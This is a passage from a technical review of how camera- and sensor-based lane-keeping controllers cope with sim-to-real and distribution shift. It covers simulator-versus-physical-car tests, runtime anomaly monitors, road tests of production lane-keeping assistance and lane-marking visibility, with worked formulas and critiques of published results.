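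The best-known use of image translation on a full-size car is in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), by Bewley and colleagues. They trained a lane-following controller with steering labels only from a simulator, then drove it on rural roads. According to Lőrincz and colleagues, it drove equally well in the simulator and on real roads.

Bewley and colleagues trained their network to translate images and steer at the same time, whereas Lőrincz and colleagues trained the translator first. In principle, joint training is better at preserving lane lines, because the steering error rises if the encoded image loses one. A translator trained alone can do well on trees and sky and still blur a thin line. Both methods need unlabelled pictures of real roads, so success with either shows that a controller can do without real steering labels, but not that it can handle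 a kind of place nobody has filmed.

### Adding depth to the picture

A controller can also depend less on colour if it uses a camera that measures distance. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Depth Matters* on a one-tenth-scale car, though they trained on recordings of real driving, not in a simulator. An experienced driver steered the car around five indoor tracks in both directions, producing about 100,000 labelled frames. The researchers combined five image-processing methods, four of which used depth, with four recurrent networks. They then tested 14 of the 20 combinations on the car, with a target of five consecutive laps each.

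Four combinations finished, all of them using depth. The combination with the lowest open-loop error was again not the best driver. It had an error of 0.0059 on recorded data, but it crashed. It processed colour and depth separately and fed the results to an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a CfC, a type of liquid network, raised the error to 0.0090, but that version completed the laps.

Only one of the four controllers that finished also coped with random noise in its input. It used an LSTM and took depth as a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. Like the earlier noise tests, this one is weak evidence of how well a controller would steer on a new floor.

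The advantage of depth images may not carry over to lanes marked with tape. Clement and colleagues marked their tracks with pipes, which stand up from the floor and show clearly in a depth image. Tape and painted lines have almost no height, so a depth image can't reveal them as it can a wall or a kerb.

### Correcting the simulator's physics

A controller can perceive the new floor correctly and still drive badly if the robot responds to commands differently than it did in simulation. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this part of the reality gap on a Duckiebot with a method called ReDRAW. It starts with a world model trained in simulation. The model compresses the camera image and the robot's speeds into a code, then predicts the next code from the current one and the command.

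The researchers then freeze this model and train a small network to correct its predictions on real driving. If u is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible next codes, and e is the correction, the new probabilities are

p = softmax(u + e).

Suppose the model scores "stays centred" at 2 and "drifts left" at 0, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the real robot pulls to the left, the correction might add 2 to the second score, making the two outcomes equally likely. The controller then trains in the corrected model before it drives the real robot. The correction needed only 10,000 real steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, and no record of how well the robot drove.

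Lanier and colleagues built the simulated track from a 3D reconstruction of the real one to reduce the appearance shift. They also randomised the camera's position, tilt and field of view, and altered the colours and light in the training images. During training in simulation, the model had to reconstruct the unaltered image, which encouraged it to leave the alterations out of its encoding.

The researchers tested controllers from four training runs, giving each five attempts at a lap. The uncorrected controller got around the track but strayed far from the lane centre, while the corrected one stayed close to it. In a harder test, they reversed the robot's commands, and only ReDRAW completed any laps.

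Both versions used the same frozen image encoder, so the improvement suggests that some of the poor lane keeping came from differences in motion rather than in the images. This isn't conclusive, because the correction was learned from real images and could also have compensated for consistent errors in how the encoder read them. Lanier and colleagues expect the method to suit only fairly simple changes in motion when real data is scarce.

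### Speed changes the correct steering

A new floor can also change a vehicle's speed. In *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Roosild (2022) measured how speed alone affects a Donkey Car's driving. Roosild recorded driving on the same track at about 14.9 and 24.3 seconds per lap, always at night to avoid reflections from a nearby window. One type of network received single images and the other three consecutive frames. The table shows how often someone had to rescue the car in 20 laps.

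| Network | Training speed | Rescues at training speed | Rescues at the other speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Fast | 2 | 16 |
| Single image | Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Three frames | Fast | 8 | 19 |
| Three frames | Slow | 0 | 20 |

The main problem for the first type of network was that the correct steering changed with speed, and a single image contains almost no information about speed. Because of the steering delay, a faster car has to turn earlier and more sharply. The network trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall, while the one trained on fast driving turned too early at low speed and hit the inside of the bend.

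When a network takes three frames as input, driving faster also changes that input, because the scene moves further between frames. To isolate this effect, Roosild removed every second frame from the slow recordings. This left the remaining images and steering labels unchanged but made the car appear to move twice as fast. The network's internal activations changed so much that a simple distance measure separated the two kinds of input perfectly, yet the average steering error rose only from 0.071 to 0.077. A detector for unfamiliar input may therefore flag a change that barely affects steering on recorded images.

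These results also make the Duckietown comparison of UNIT and domain randomisation harder to interpret. Lőrincz and colleagues chose the best speed for each controller, so some of the difference between the controllers may come from how well the chosen speed suited each one.

### A floor with a third less grip

In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) trained one-tenth-scale racing cars on two tracks with a resin-coated floor and two on asphalt, then moved to a new track on polished concrete. Using a force gauge, they measured 30% to 39% less sideways friction there than on the training tracks.

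Their controller had no camera input, so the floor's appearance couldn't affect it directly. It received measurements such as the car's position relative to a planned racing line, its speed and its estimated tyre forces. The researchers report that the lower friction still made adaptation much harder. After 15 minutes of further training on the concrete, the controller averaged 10.44 seconds per lap, compared with 10.97 for the better of two conventional controllers. None of the controllers they trained in simulation worked on the real car, although they had fitted the simulator's tyre model to real data.

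The importance of friction depends on speed. A car going around a bend of radius r at speed v needs a friction coefficient of at least

μ = v²/(gr),

where g is 9.81 m/s². The highest possible cornering speed is proportional to the square root of μ, so 30% to 39% less friction lowers it by 16% to 22%. A racing car already near its limit will slide. Kalapos and colleagues' robot averaged about 0.29 metres per second, which on a bend with a 0.25-metre radius requires a coefficient of only 0.03. Almost any dry floor provides more than that. For such a slow robot, a new floor is more likely to matter through wheel slip when it starts or turns, or through a change in speed.

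Polished concrete is also shiny, so a camera-driven car moved there from asphalt would meet reflections and low grip together.

### Separating appearance from grip

Two quick checks can roughly separate a floor's effect on the camera image from its effect on the car's motion. If the network steers differently on the two floors in the parked-car test described earlier, the image is the cause. The tester can then switch the network off and send the same recorded commands to the car on both floors, at the same battery charge. If the paths differ, the floor is changing how the car moves.

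A full experiment covers all four combinations of old and new appearance and old and new grip. To change only the appearance, the tester can cover both floors with the same clear film, provided the film doesn't add much glare. To change only the grip, the tester can stay on the old floor and wrap the tyres in smooth tape until a force gauge gives the same reading as on the new floor. Lap times show whether the speed has changed. Swapping a lamp is simpler because it doesn't affect grip, although some cameras lengthen their exposure in dim light, which adds blur and delay.

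Suppose the car completes 95% of its runs with the old appearance and grip, 70% when only the appearance changes, 90% when only the grip changes, and 50% when both change. The new appearance alone lowers the completion rate by 25 points and the new grip alone by 5, but together they lower it by 45, which is 15 more than the sum. This could happen if glare makes the car steer late and the slippery floor then keeps it from recovering. With 100 independent runs per combination, the 25-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points. The extra 15 points have a margin of about 15, because that figure depends on all four completion rates. Halving that margin would take about 400 runs per combination.

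## Does a simulator test predict what a physical car will do?

A controller trained in simulation may drive well on a real floor even if the simulator poorly predicts where it will fail. Testers need those predictions because they can run thousands of simulated drives for every physical one. A simulator can mislead them by predicting a failure that the physical car wouldn't have, which wastes time, or by predicting a pass when the car would leave its lane, which is more dangerous.

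### The same track in two worlds

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran the same tests on a 1:16-scale Donkey Car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The researchers loaded a high-resolution photograph of it into the simulator and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate.

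The researchers used three network designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, a simpler network with three convolutional layers. They trained each design once on 30 laps of human driving on the real track and once on 30 laps in the simulator, which gave six networks. Each network then drove 50 laps in the environment it was trained in without leaving the track.

The simulator records the car's exact position, but the physical car had only a camera. To estimate the physical car's cross-track error, the researchers used CycleGAN, which, like UNIT, learns to translate between simulated and real images without matched pairs. They turned 5,362 simulated images with known cross-track errors into realistic ones, then trained another network to estimate the error from the translated images.

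The researchers checked the estimates by placing the real car by hand at five positions across the track. The average error was 2.34 centimetres, about 4% of the track's width, but the true error may be larger. The training data used the same five positions, so the check doesn't measure accuracy between them. CycleGAN had also trained on 6,639 real images and the check used 6,638, so these may be largely the same images.

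Over the 50 laps, the distribution of steering commands did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical cars for any of the three designs. Cross-track errors differed for all three, but the difference was large only for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections.

Matching steering distributions are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Any car that completes this track needs roughly the same mix of left, right and straight-ahead commands. Comparing the mixes also ignores when the car gives each command, so two cars with the same mix can follow quite different paths.

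### How often the results agreed

The researchers then distorted the camera images during driving with 19 types of corruption, each at five strengths. They tested these on three network designs, which made 285 configurations, and ran each for one lap in simulation and one on the physical car. The other 72 of the study's 642 runs used adversarial perturbations, which are image changes calculated to mislead a particular network. These did less harm on the physical car than in simulation.

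Each run received a severity score: 0 for a clean lap, 2 to 6 if the car left the track and recovered, and 11 to 15 if it never recovered, with higher scores for earlier failures. The physical and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of the 285 configurations. The physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. The table shows the number of clean laps.

| Distortion | Runs per network | DAVE-2: simulator | DAVE-2: car | Chauffeur: simulator | Chauffeur: car | Epoch: simulator | Epoch: car |
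|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Blur | 25 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weather | 20 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Luminance | 15 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower resolution | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| All | 95 | 38 | 29 | 32 | 27 | 18 | 23 |

The overall success rates were close, at 31% in simulation and 28% on the physical car. The simulated and physical tests differed more in how often the car left the track and recovered, which happened in 45 simulated runs and 15 physical ones.

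The luminance tests changed brightness, contrast and saturation at five strengths each, giving 15 runs. DAVE-2 completed 7 runs in simulation but only 1 on the car, while Epoch completed 5 in each setting. Runs with the same distortion aren't independent trials, so a large difference in just one distortion could account for five runs of DAVE-2's six-run drop.

The 58% figure counts only exact matches in severity. If results are scored only as pass or fail, the published numbers imply that the simulator and the physical car agreed in at least about 80% of cases. But strong distortions make a car fail in almost any setting, so two unrelated sets of results with these success rates would agree nearly 60% of the time by chance. A more useful figure for a tester deciding whether to trust a simulator pass is that 25 of the 86 simulator successes the researchers followed up (29%) failed on the physical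 car.

### What separate training and cropping leave out

The study trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, so it doesn't test direct transfer, where the same network passes in the simulator and then drives the car. Some disagreements between the simulated and physical results may come from differences between the trained networks. Training each network twice in the same world and comparing the two copies would have shown how much disagreement to expect from training alone.

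The study also provides little evidence about backgrounds. The researchers removed the top 100 of 240 pixel rows, which cut out the room above the horizon, and the physical car drove in the same room where it had trained. The luminance changes were also digital. The results therefore don't show whether a simulator can predict the effect of a new lamp or a glossy floor.

### Testing one network in both worlds

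Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested direct transfer in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained DAVE-2 on 50 laps of a physical track in a robotics laboratory, where a Donkey Car had to follow the lane and steer around obstacles. They then ran the same network in simulation, on the physical car with simulated images, on the physical car with virtual obstacles added to its real images (mixed reality), and on the physical car with no simulated input. The table shows how many runs failed.

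| Test | Simulation | Physical car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laboratory, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Second room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the test with obstacles near a bend, the simulator predicted a failure every time, but the physical car did not fail. The physical car did fail when it was given simulated images, which suggests that the images caused the false alarms. Given the same commands, the simulated car also turned left more tightly, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres.

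The second room had a different floor colour, a more cluttered background, lane lines 3 centimetres wide instead of 10, and no dotted centre line. The simulator copied this floor and these markings, but the network passed every simulated run and failed every physical one. This is the most direct evidence here that a network can pass in simulation and still fail in a new room. The cause of the failures is unclear, because the track's shape and the obstacles' positions changed too. Three failures in three runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of little more than a third.

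Mixed reality matched the physical outcome in all three tests. But a match was very likely in the second room, because everything in the camera image except the obstacles was real. To test a new room this way, someone has to take the car there and drive it, which is most of the work of a physical test.

Another controller, which found obstacles with a depth sensor, completed all its runs in the second room. Lambertenghi and colleagues credit the sensor, but this controller also got its position from motion-capture cameras around the track, so it didn't need to see the lane.

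### Choosing which simulated passes to repeat

If 29% of simulated passes fail on the car, a tester with limited time needs to know which ones to repeat. *Mind the Gap!* tests a method based on Monte Carlo dropout. As in Aich and colleagues' open-loop scores, the network processes each image K times with random parts switched off. The uncertainty is the variance of the K steering outputs,

U(x) = (1/K) Σ [fₖ(x) − f̄(x)]²,

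where fₖ(x) is the output on the k-th pass and f̄(x) is the average. Suppose four passes give 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.0002. Outputs of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 have the same average but a variance of 0.025. In the simulator, K was 64.

The researchers averaged the uncertainty over each run and selected the simulator successes above the median. Of the 86 runs, this selected 42, and 21 of those failed on the car, compared with 4 of the other 44. Repeating only the selected runs on the car would therefore have caught 21 of the 25 physical failures, compared with about 12 for a random half. Selecting runs by their cross-track error in the simulator didn't work.

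The method missed four failures, all of them runs in which the car never recovered. That is 19% of the 21 failures of that kind. The paper reports 5% because it divides the four by all 86 runs. The reported saving of about 13 hours looks too high, since skipping 44 five-minute runs saves 3.7 hours.

The uncertainty came from networks trained in simulation, while the failures came from different networks trained on real images. The method may therefore be finding distortions that are hard for any such network, rather than weaknesses in one controller. If so, repeating the strongest distortions that passed might work just as well, but the study doesn't test this.

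### Detecting unfamiliar images on the road

Another option is to check, while the car drives, whether its camera images still resemble the ones the controller was trained on. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called SelfOracle that does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained on the controller's training images. As in Baresi and colleagues' scenery tests, a larger reconstruction error indicates a less familiar image.

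SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on training images. In the published example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of familiar images puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting them on 1% puts it at about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

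The researchers tested it in the Udacity simulator with three driving networks on three tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These results are for a variational autoencoder, one of the best versions tested.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in familiar conditions |
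|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in familiar conditions, but the detailed results list 4.6% at that setting. The rate is measured per three-second window, so 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter setting reduces this to two or three an hour but misses 44% of failures. In changed conditions, the looser setting produced 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones.

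Some of the false alarms are unavoidable with this method because unfamiliar input doesn't always make steering much worse, as Roosild found with skipped frames. The early warnings may be easier to achieve in this test than on a real road. As Stocco, Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the darkness and weather built up gradually over a minute, so the images were already unusual well before the car failed.

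All these tests took place in simulation. Later researchers have used SelfOracle as a baseline for new monitors. *MarMot* (2023), for example, retrained SelfOracle's four autoencoder types on data from its own driving networks. If a monitor raises an alarm in a new room, a tester has a reason not to rely on simulator results from familiar conditions, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the car is safe.

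### Combining simulators

Many companies that test driving software have no accurate digital twin of the car. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) propose using two general-purpose simulators together, which they call digital siblings. They used Udacity and BeamNG, which models how a car's body bends, to try to predict failures in a third simulator, Donkey Car's digital twin.

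They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on data from all three simulators, then searched for difficult roads in Udacity and BeamNG and ran every road in both. They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature and calculated each group's failure rate in each simulator. They then multiplied the two rates to get a combined prediction, so a group with an 80% failure rate in one simulator and no failures in the other gets a prediction of zero.

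The table shows how closely each prediction correlated with the failure rates in the digital twin. The researchers trained and tested one version of each network on ordinary simulated images and another on images that CycleGAN had translated to look real.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
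| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The pair had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but in two of those its lead was 0.01 or less. The researchers also scored how well each method identified the groups of roads with failures. A perfect score is 1, and chance is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The pair scored between 0.40 and 0.74 and again came first in four of six cases. Its main benefit may be that it protects testers from choosing the worse simulator, since without a twin they can't know which one that is.

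The siblings and their target, a digital twin, were all simulated. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin in place of a physical car by citing *Mind the Gap!*, which found that steering distributions matched between the two. But *Mind the Gap!* also found that cross-track errors differed and that many tests that passed in simulation failed on the physical car.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) run each road in two simulators while searching for failures. Their method, MultiSim, favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators, and by a similar amount. They tested three controllers: DAVE-2, a vision transformer, and a network that also receives the planned path. They counted a failure as confirmed if it recurred in all five repeat runs in every simulator left out of the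 search.

On average, the left-out simulators confirmed 70% of MultiSim's failures, 65% of those from digital siblings and 47% of those from single simulators. Some of this gap comes from the procedure. A failure found by a pair had already occurred in both simulators and needed confirmation in only one more, while a failure from a single simulator needed confirmation in two. If each left-out simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, only 49% would be confirmed by both.

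The best pair of simulators also depended on the controller. Failures found with BeamNG and Donkey Car together had a confirmation rate of about 98% for DAVE-2 and the transformer, but only 26% for the network that received the planned path. For that network, BeamNG and Udacity had the highest rate, at 80%. A tester with a new controller wouldn't know in advance which pair to use.

### What it means when simulators disagree

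Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey Car would disagree. It scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed disagreements and false alarms. In the example they inspected for DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads the car completed and those on which it failed. A small difference in steering or rendering can change the result on such borderline roads.

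Some disagreements come from the simulators themselves. The car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a short stretch of road led into a left-hand bend, but it stayed in its lane in Donkey Car. The same simulator can also give different results when a test is repeated. A disagreement alone doesn't show which simulator is closer to the physical car.

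Both multi-simulator methods prioritize failures that the simulators agree on. This reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real failure that only one simulator reproduces, and it can't reveal a failure that none of them reproduces. The tests in both studies varied the road's shape but kept its appearance nearly constant, with plain asphalt on green grass, so a controller that fails on a glossy floor could pass every test.

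Roads on which simulators disagree are good candidates for physical tests. A physical run there shows which simulator was right, and the tester can then check whether the same simulator is right on similar roads. Some physical runs should still use roads that the controller passes in every simulator, because comparing simulators can't reveal a flaw they all share.

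## What full-size cars show on public roads

Lane-keeping assistance is now common enough for researchers to test it in ordinary cars. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86.3% of US cars from the 2023 model year have it. Unlike DAVE-2, these systems generally detect the lane lines first and then calculate the steering.

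Road tests show where production cars have trouble, but they can't show that distribution shift is the cause, mainly because makers seldom disclose how much of a system is a neural network or which roads the network was trained on. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silence Is Not Assurance* that outsiders can record only what the car reports about its own perception. If a car loses the lane on a wet road, wet roads may have been missing from its training data, but the lines may also have been too faint for any camera, or the maker may have limited how hard the system can steer.

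### Two Dutch road tests

*Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* (Reddy, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes a March 2019 test of two cars in the Dutch province of North Holland. One, a Volkswagen e-Golf, steered itself with its lane-keeping system, though its driver could take over at any time. The other, a Toyota Auris, only warned of lane departures, so a person steered it throughout. The cars drove two routes of about 600 kilometres, by day and by night, in clear, cloudy and rainy weather.

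Cameras filmed each dashboard, which showed whether the car had detected both lane lines, one or neither. The researchers used only driving above 60 kilometres per hour and fitted a mixed multinomial logit model, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of each outcome. For detecting both lines rather than neither, it has the form

log[P(both)/P(neither)] = α + u + β_visibility + β_speed,

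where α is a baseline, u an adjustment for each car, and the β terms the effects of seven combinations of light and weather and four speed ranges.

Both cars detected both lines most of the time. The model gives the best odds of detection for rain by day, followed by dry nights without street lights, cloudy days, clear days, dry nights under street lights, rainy nights without street lights, and rainy nights under them. Reddy and colleagues attribute the good results on dry, unlit nights to the strong contrast between lines and road. Almost all the daytime rain was light and almost all the heavy rain fell at night, so the high rank of daytime rain doesn't mean that rain helps. In a fairer comparison, between dark roads with and without rain, rain made detection worse.

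The link between visibility and detection is statistically significant across 99,500 readings, but it isn't strong. The published test result corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Successive readings from one stretch of road also aren't independent. The data come from only two cars, so they are limited evidence of how other car models would perform.

The researchers had position data from only one daytime session, in which the Volkswagen drove about 6.7 centimetres further left on left-hand bends than on straight roads, and about 6 centimetres further left in lanes no wider than 2.5 metres. Visibility didn't change during that session, and the researchers didn't record the type or quality of the markings, so the test provides no estimate of how rain, darkness or marking quality affected the car's position in the lane.

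Chaudhary's (2021) master's thesis, *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System*, reports a second Dutch road test, with two unnamed cars, X and Y. Car X detected the lane equally well in all the conditions it encountered. Car Y did significantly worse with dashed lines than with continuous ones, much worse on wet roads, and worse by day than at night. It failed to detect lanes narrower than 3 metres.

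Both cars kept their position in the lane better in dry weather and at night, although these conditions didn't affect car X's detection. With continuous lines on both sides, car Y drove closest to the lane centre, while car X moved far to the left. A finding about markings from one make may therefore not apply to another.

### How much the dashboard misses

Both Dutch tests measured detection from dashboard displays. Yang and colleagues tested how complete such displays are, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 models from Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda. A separate windscreen camera ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to estimate its confidence in the lane lines.

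Nobody knew how visible the markings truly were in each second, so Yang and colleagues used a latent-class model, which treats several imperfect signals as signs of one hidden state. The signals were the dashboard status, openpilot's confidence and hard steering by the driver. If their errors are independent for a given true state, the model can estimate how often each signal is right from the pattern of agreement between them.

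By this estimate, the dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds when markings were hard to see. The figure was 79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai. In a simpler count, the dashboard reported a lost lane in 1,818 (45%) of the 4,054 seconds when openpilot's confidence was low. Some of the remaining seconds may not be errors, because the factory system may still detect a line that openpilot has lost.

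When openpilot had low confidence but the dashboard showed a detected lane, and the driver wasn't in control, the car's position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. Some of the extra movement could be measurement noise, because openpilot also supplied the position estimates, which are probably less accurate when it barely detects the lines.

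Faded markings had opposite effects on different makes. After adjustment for other conditions, Hyundai cars reported a lost lane in 23% of seconds on faded markings, compared with 14% on clear ones, and Hondas in 9% compared with 5%. For Toyota the share fell from 31% to 21%. One explanation is that the share depends on how long each loss lasts. If the status switches to "lost" at rate λ₁ and back at rate λ₂, the share of time it spends there is

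p = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂).

On faded markings, Toyota's system lost detection of the lane at 0.95 times the rate on clear ones (λ₁) and regained it at 1.57 times the rate (λ₂). These changes account for the observed fall in the undetected share from 31% to 21%. The share fell mainly because the status returned to "detected" sooner, not because the lane was easier to see, though the change in λ₂ could be chance.

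### What makes a line visible to a camera

At night, a line stands out mainly because it sends headlight beams back towards the car. Retroreflectivity measures how well it does this, in millicandelas per square metre per lux. A separate coefficient describes how bright the line looks under diffuse daylight. Contrast ratio compares the line with the road:

C = (R_line − R_road)/R_road,

where R is the retroreflectivity at night. Applying the same formula to the daylight coefficient gives a daytime contrast ratio.

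In *Reference Machine Vision for ADAS Functions*, Nayak, Rathinam and Pike (2021) measured how markings affect three neural lane detectors. They laid strips of four marking materials on a closed runway in Texas and filmed them from a car. They scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the real lines and few false ones. The table shows scores for the least and most retroreflective materials, with contrast ratios calculated from the northbound measurements.

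| Material | Daytime contrast | Daytime F1 | Night contrast | Night F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least retroreflective | 1.4 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0.79 |
| Most retroreflective | 1.4 | 0.71 | 77 | 0.82 |

Night contrast was 18 times as high for the best material, but F1 rose by only about 0.04. Once a line is clearly brighter than the road, more contrast may do little to improve detection. The two materials also marked opposite sides of the same lane, so detecting one may have helped the network find the other.

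The gaps between strips mattered more. At night, F1 was 0.87 with 30-foot gaps (9 metres) and 0.73 with 40-foot gaps (12 metres). Widening the strips from 4 to 6 inches made little difference at night and lowered F1 by about 0.05 during the day. That was unexpected, since a wider line gives the detector more pixels. *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut* (Shaon, Orlova and Jackson, 2024) describes an earlier US test with aftermarket cameras, in which 6-inch tape consistently improved daytime detection on wet roads. Extra width may help mainly when the line is hard to see.

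Nayak and colleagues also ran the detectors on seven public roads that were not in the training data. The best detector's F1 score on South College Avenue fell from 0.69 in the morning to 0.39 in the evening, when the car drove towards the low sun. On Leonard Road, where the evening sun was behind the car, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77. Evening sun can therefore help or hurt detection depending on the direction of travel, and labelling a test only "sunny" would hide this difference.

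The researchers were surprised that the detectors scored poorly at night on two highways with highly reflective lines. In the published table, two of the three detectors have the same night-time scores on one of these highways as on a city road, to three decimal places, although the number of images differs. Someone may have copied results into the wrong row, so these scores are weak evidence against a benefit from reflective lines.

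Results from production cars were less clear. In the Connecticut study, partly funded by the US highway agency, Consumer Reports drove eight models over roads whose markings the researchers had measured. Shaon and colleagues could compare five of the models and found no apparent relationship between lane detection and the markings' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast. Some cars detected lines only 3 inches wide. However, blurry video, location errors and changes to the roadworks schedule reduced the usable data, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also relied again on the dashboard to tell when a car had detected the lines, and the dashboard may not show many losses of detection.

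### Worn lines, leftover lines and false lines

The failures Shaon and colleagues identified often occurred where the markings changed. Cars lost the lane when a line switched from yellow to white or from solid to dashed, when the lane was unusually wide, or when an object covered the line. In one case the display took three seconds to show the lane again. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 54 metres in that time.

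Cars also mistook other things for lane markings. In Connecticut, they detected a pavement joint and a raised kerb as markings. The Dutch Volkswagen sometimes followed strips of road repair, and it drove very close to the verge when it mistook the border between asphalt and grass for a line. Either a learned shortcut feature or a hand-written edge detector could cause such errors.

Roadworks can leave the remains of old lines near new or temporary ones. Dark scars from removed paint and strips of crack sealant can also look like lines. Higher contrast doesn't help a controller find the right line if the old one is clearer. Suppose a controller centres the car between the two lines it detects. If it uses an old line 0.5 metres inside the real left-hand one, its target moves 0.25 metres to the right. If both old lines are 0.5 metres to the right of the new ones and it follows that pair, its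 target moves 0.5 metres to the right.

### From detected lines to steering

Wang and colleagues separated failures of detection from failures of planning and control, using data on more than 60 car models from *OpenLKA* (2025), a public collection of over 280 hours of driving. They compared cases in which a car strayed more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre or its lane keeping switched off with a similar amount of normal driving.

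Faded lines, low contrast with the road and sharp bends were the strongest individual factors in failures. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a lorry was passing on that side. This is consistent with a failure to detect the lines. However, the distances to the lines again came from openpilot, so some of the apparent drift on faded markings could be measurement error.

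Other cars detected the lane and still drifted. Where two roads merged, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres to the left although it clearly detected the lines, and its lane keeping later switched off. On a sharp left-hand bend, the same model ran 1.2 metres wide. The researchers think a safety limit on steering force or steering speed kept it from turning quickly enough, which better images wouldn't have fixed.

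Across bends, they fitted

d = −8.327κ + 0.214,

where d is the distance from the lane centre in metres and κ the curvature. The negative slope means that cars drift towards the outside of the bend, as the simple steering model predicts. In that model the slope is −L/k₁, so a wheelbase of 2.7 metres gives a k₁ of about 0.32 radians per metre. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, the slope accounts for only 8 centimetres of drift, far less than the Hyundai's 1.2 metres. Nor do all cars drift outwards: the Dutch Volkswagen moved towards the inside of left-hand bends.

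Research on lane detectors offers a cleaner measurement of distribution shift because the training data are known. *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025) tested a lightweight version of the CLRerNet detector trained on CULane, a large set of city driving images. Its F1 score was 79.1% on CULane's test images and 65.9% on CurveLanes, a set with more bends and more varied lane layouts. Because the two sets may not be equally difficult, a fairer comparison is with the same network trained on CurveLanes, which scored 84.8% on that set, about 19 points higher than the version trained on CULane.

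Three further passes of training on CurveLanes raised the score from 65.9% to 79.0%, but the score on CULane fell to 66.5%. To avoid this loss, Khan and colleagues kept a separate copy of the later layers for each dataset and trained a classifier to choose between them. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but it had trained on images from every dataset it had to recognise, so this doesn't show how it would handle an entirely new kind of road.

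A score of this kind doesn't measure steering. Khan and colleagues drew each detected line and each real one as strips 30 pixels wide, and counted a match if the overlap was at least half of their combined area. For two parallel strips s pixels apart, that requires

(30 − s)/(30 + s) ≥ 0.5,

so s can be as large as 10 pixels. A detector that placed every line 10 pixels too far left could still score 100%. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the error is 0.1 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 0.3 metres at 30 metres. It would also be a constant bias instead of random noise. Conversely, missing a line two lanes away lowers F1 but may have no effect on steering.

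### A car steered from one fisheye camera

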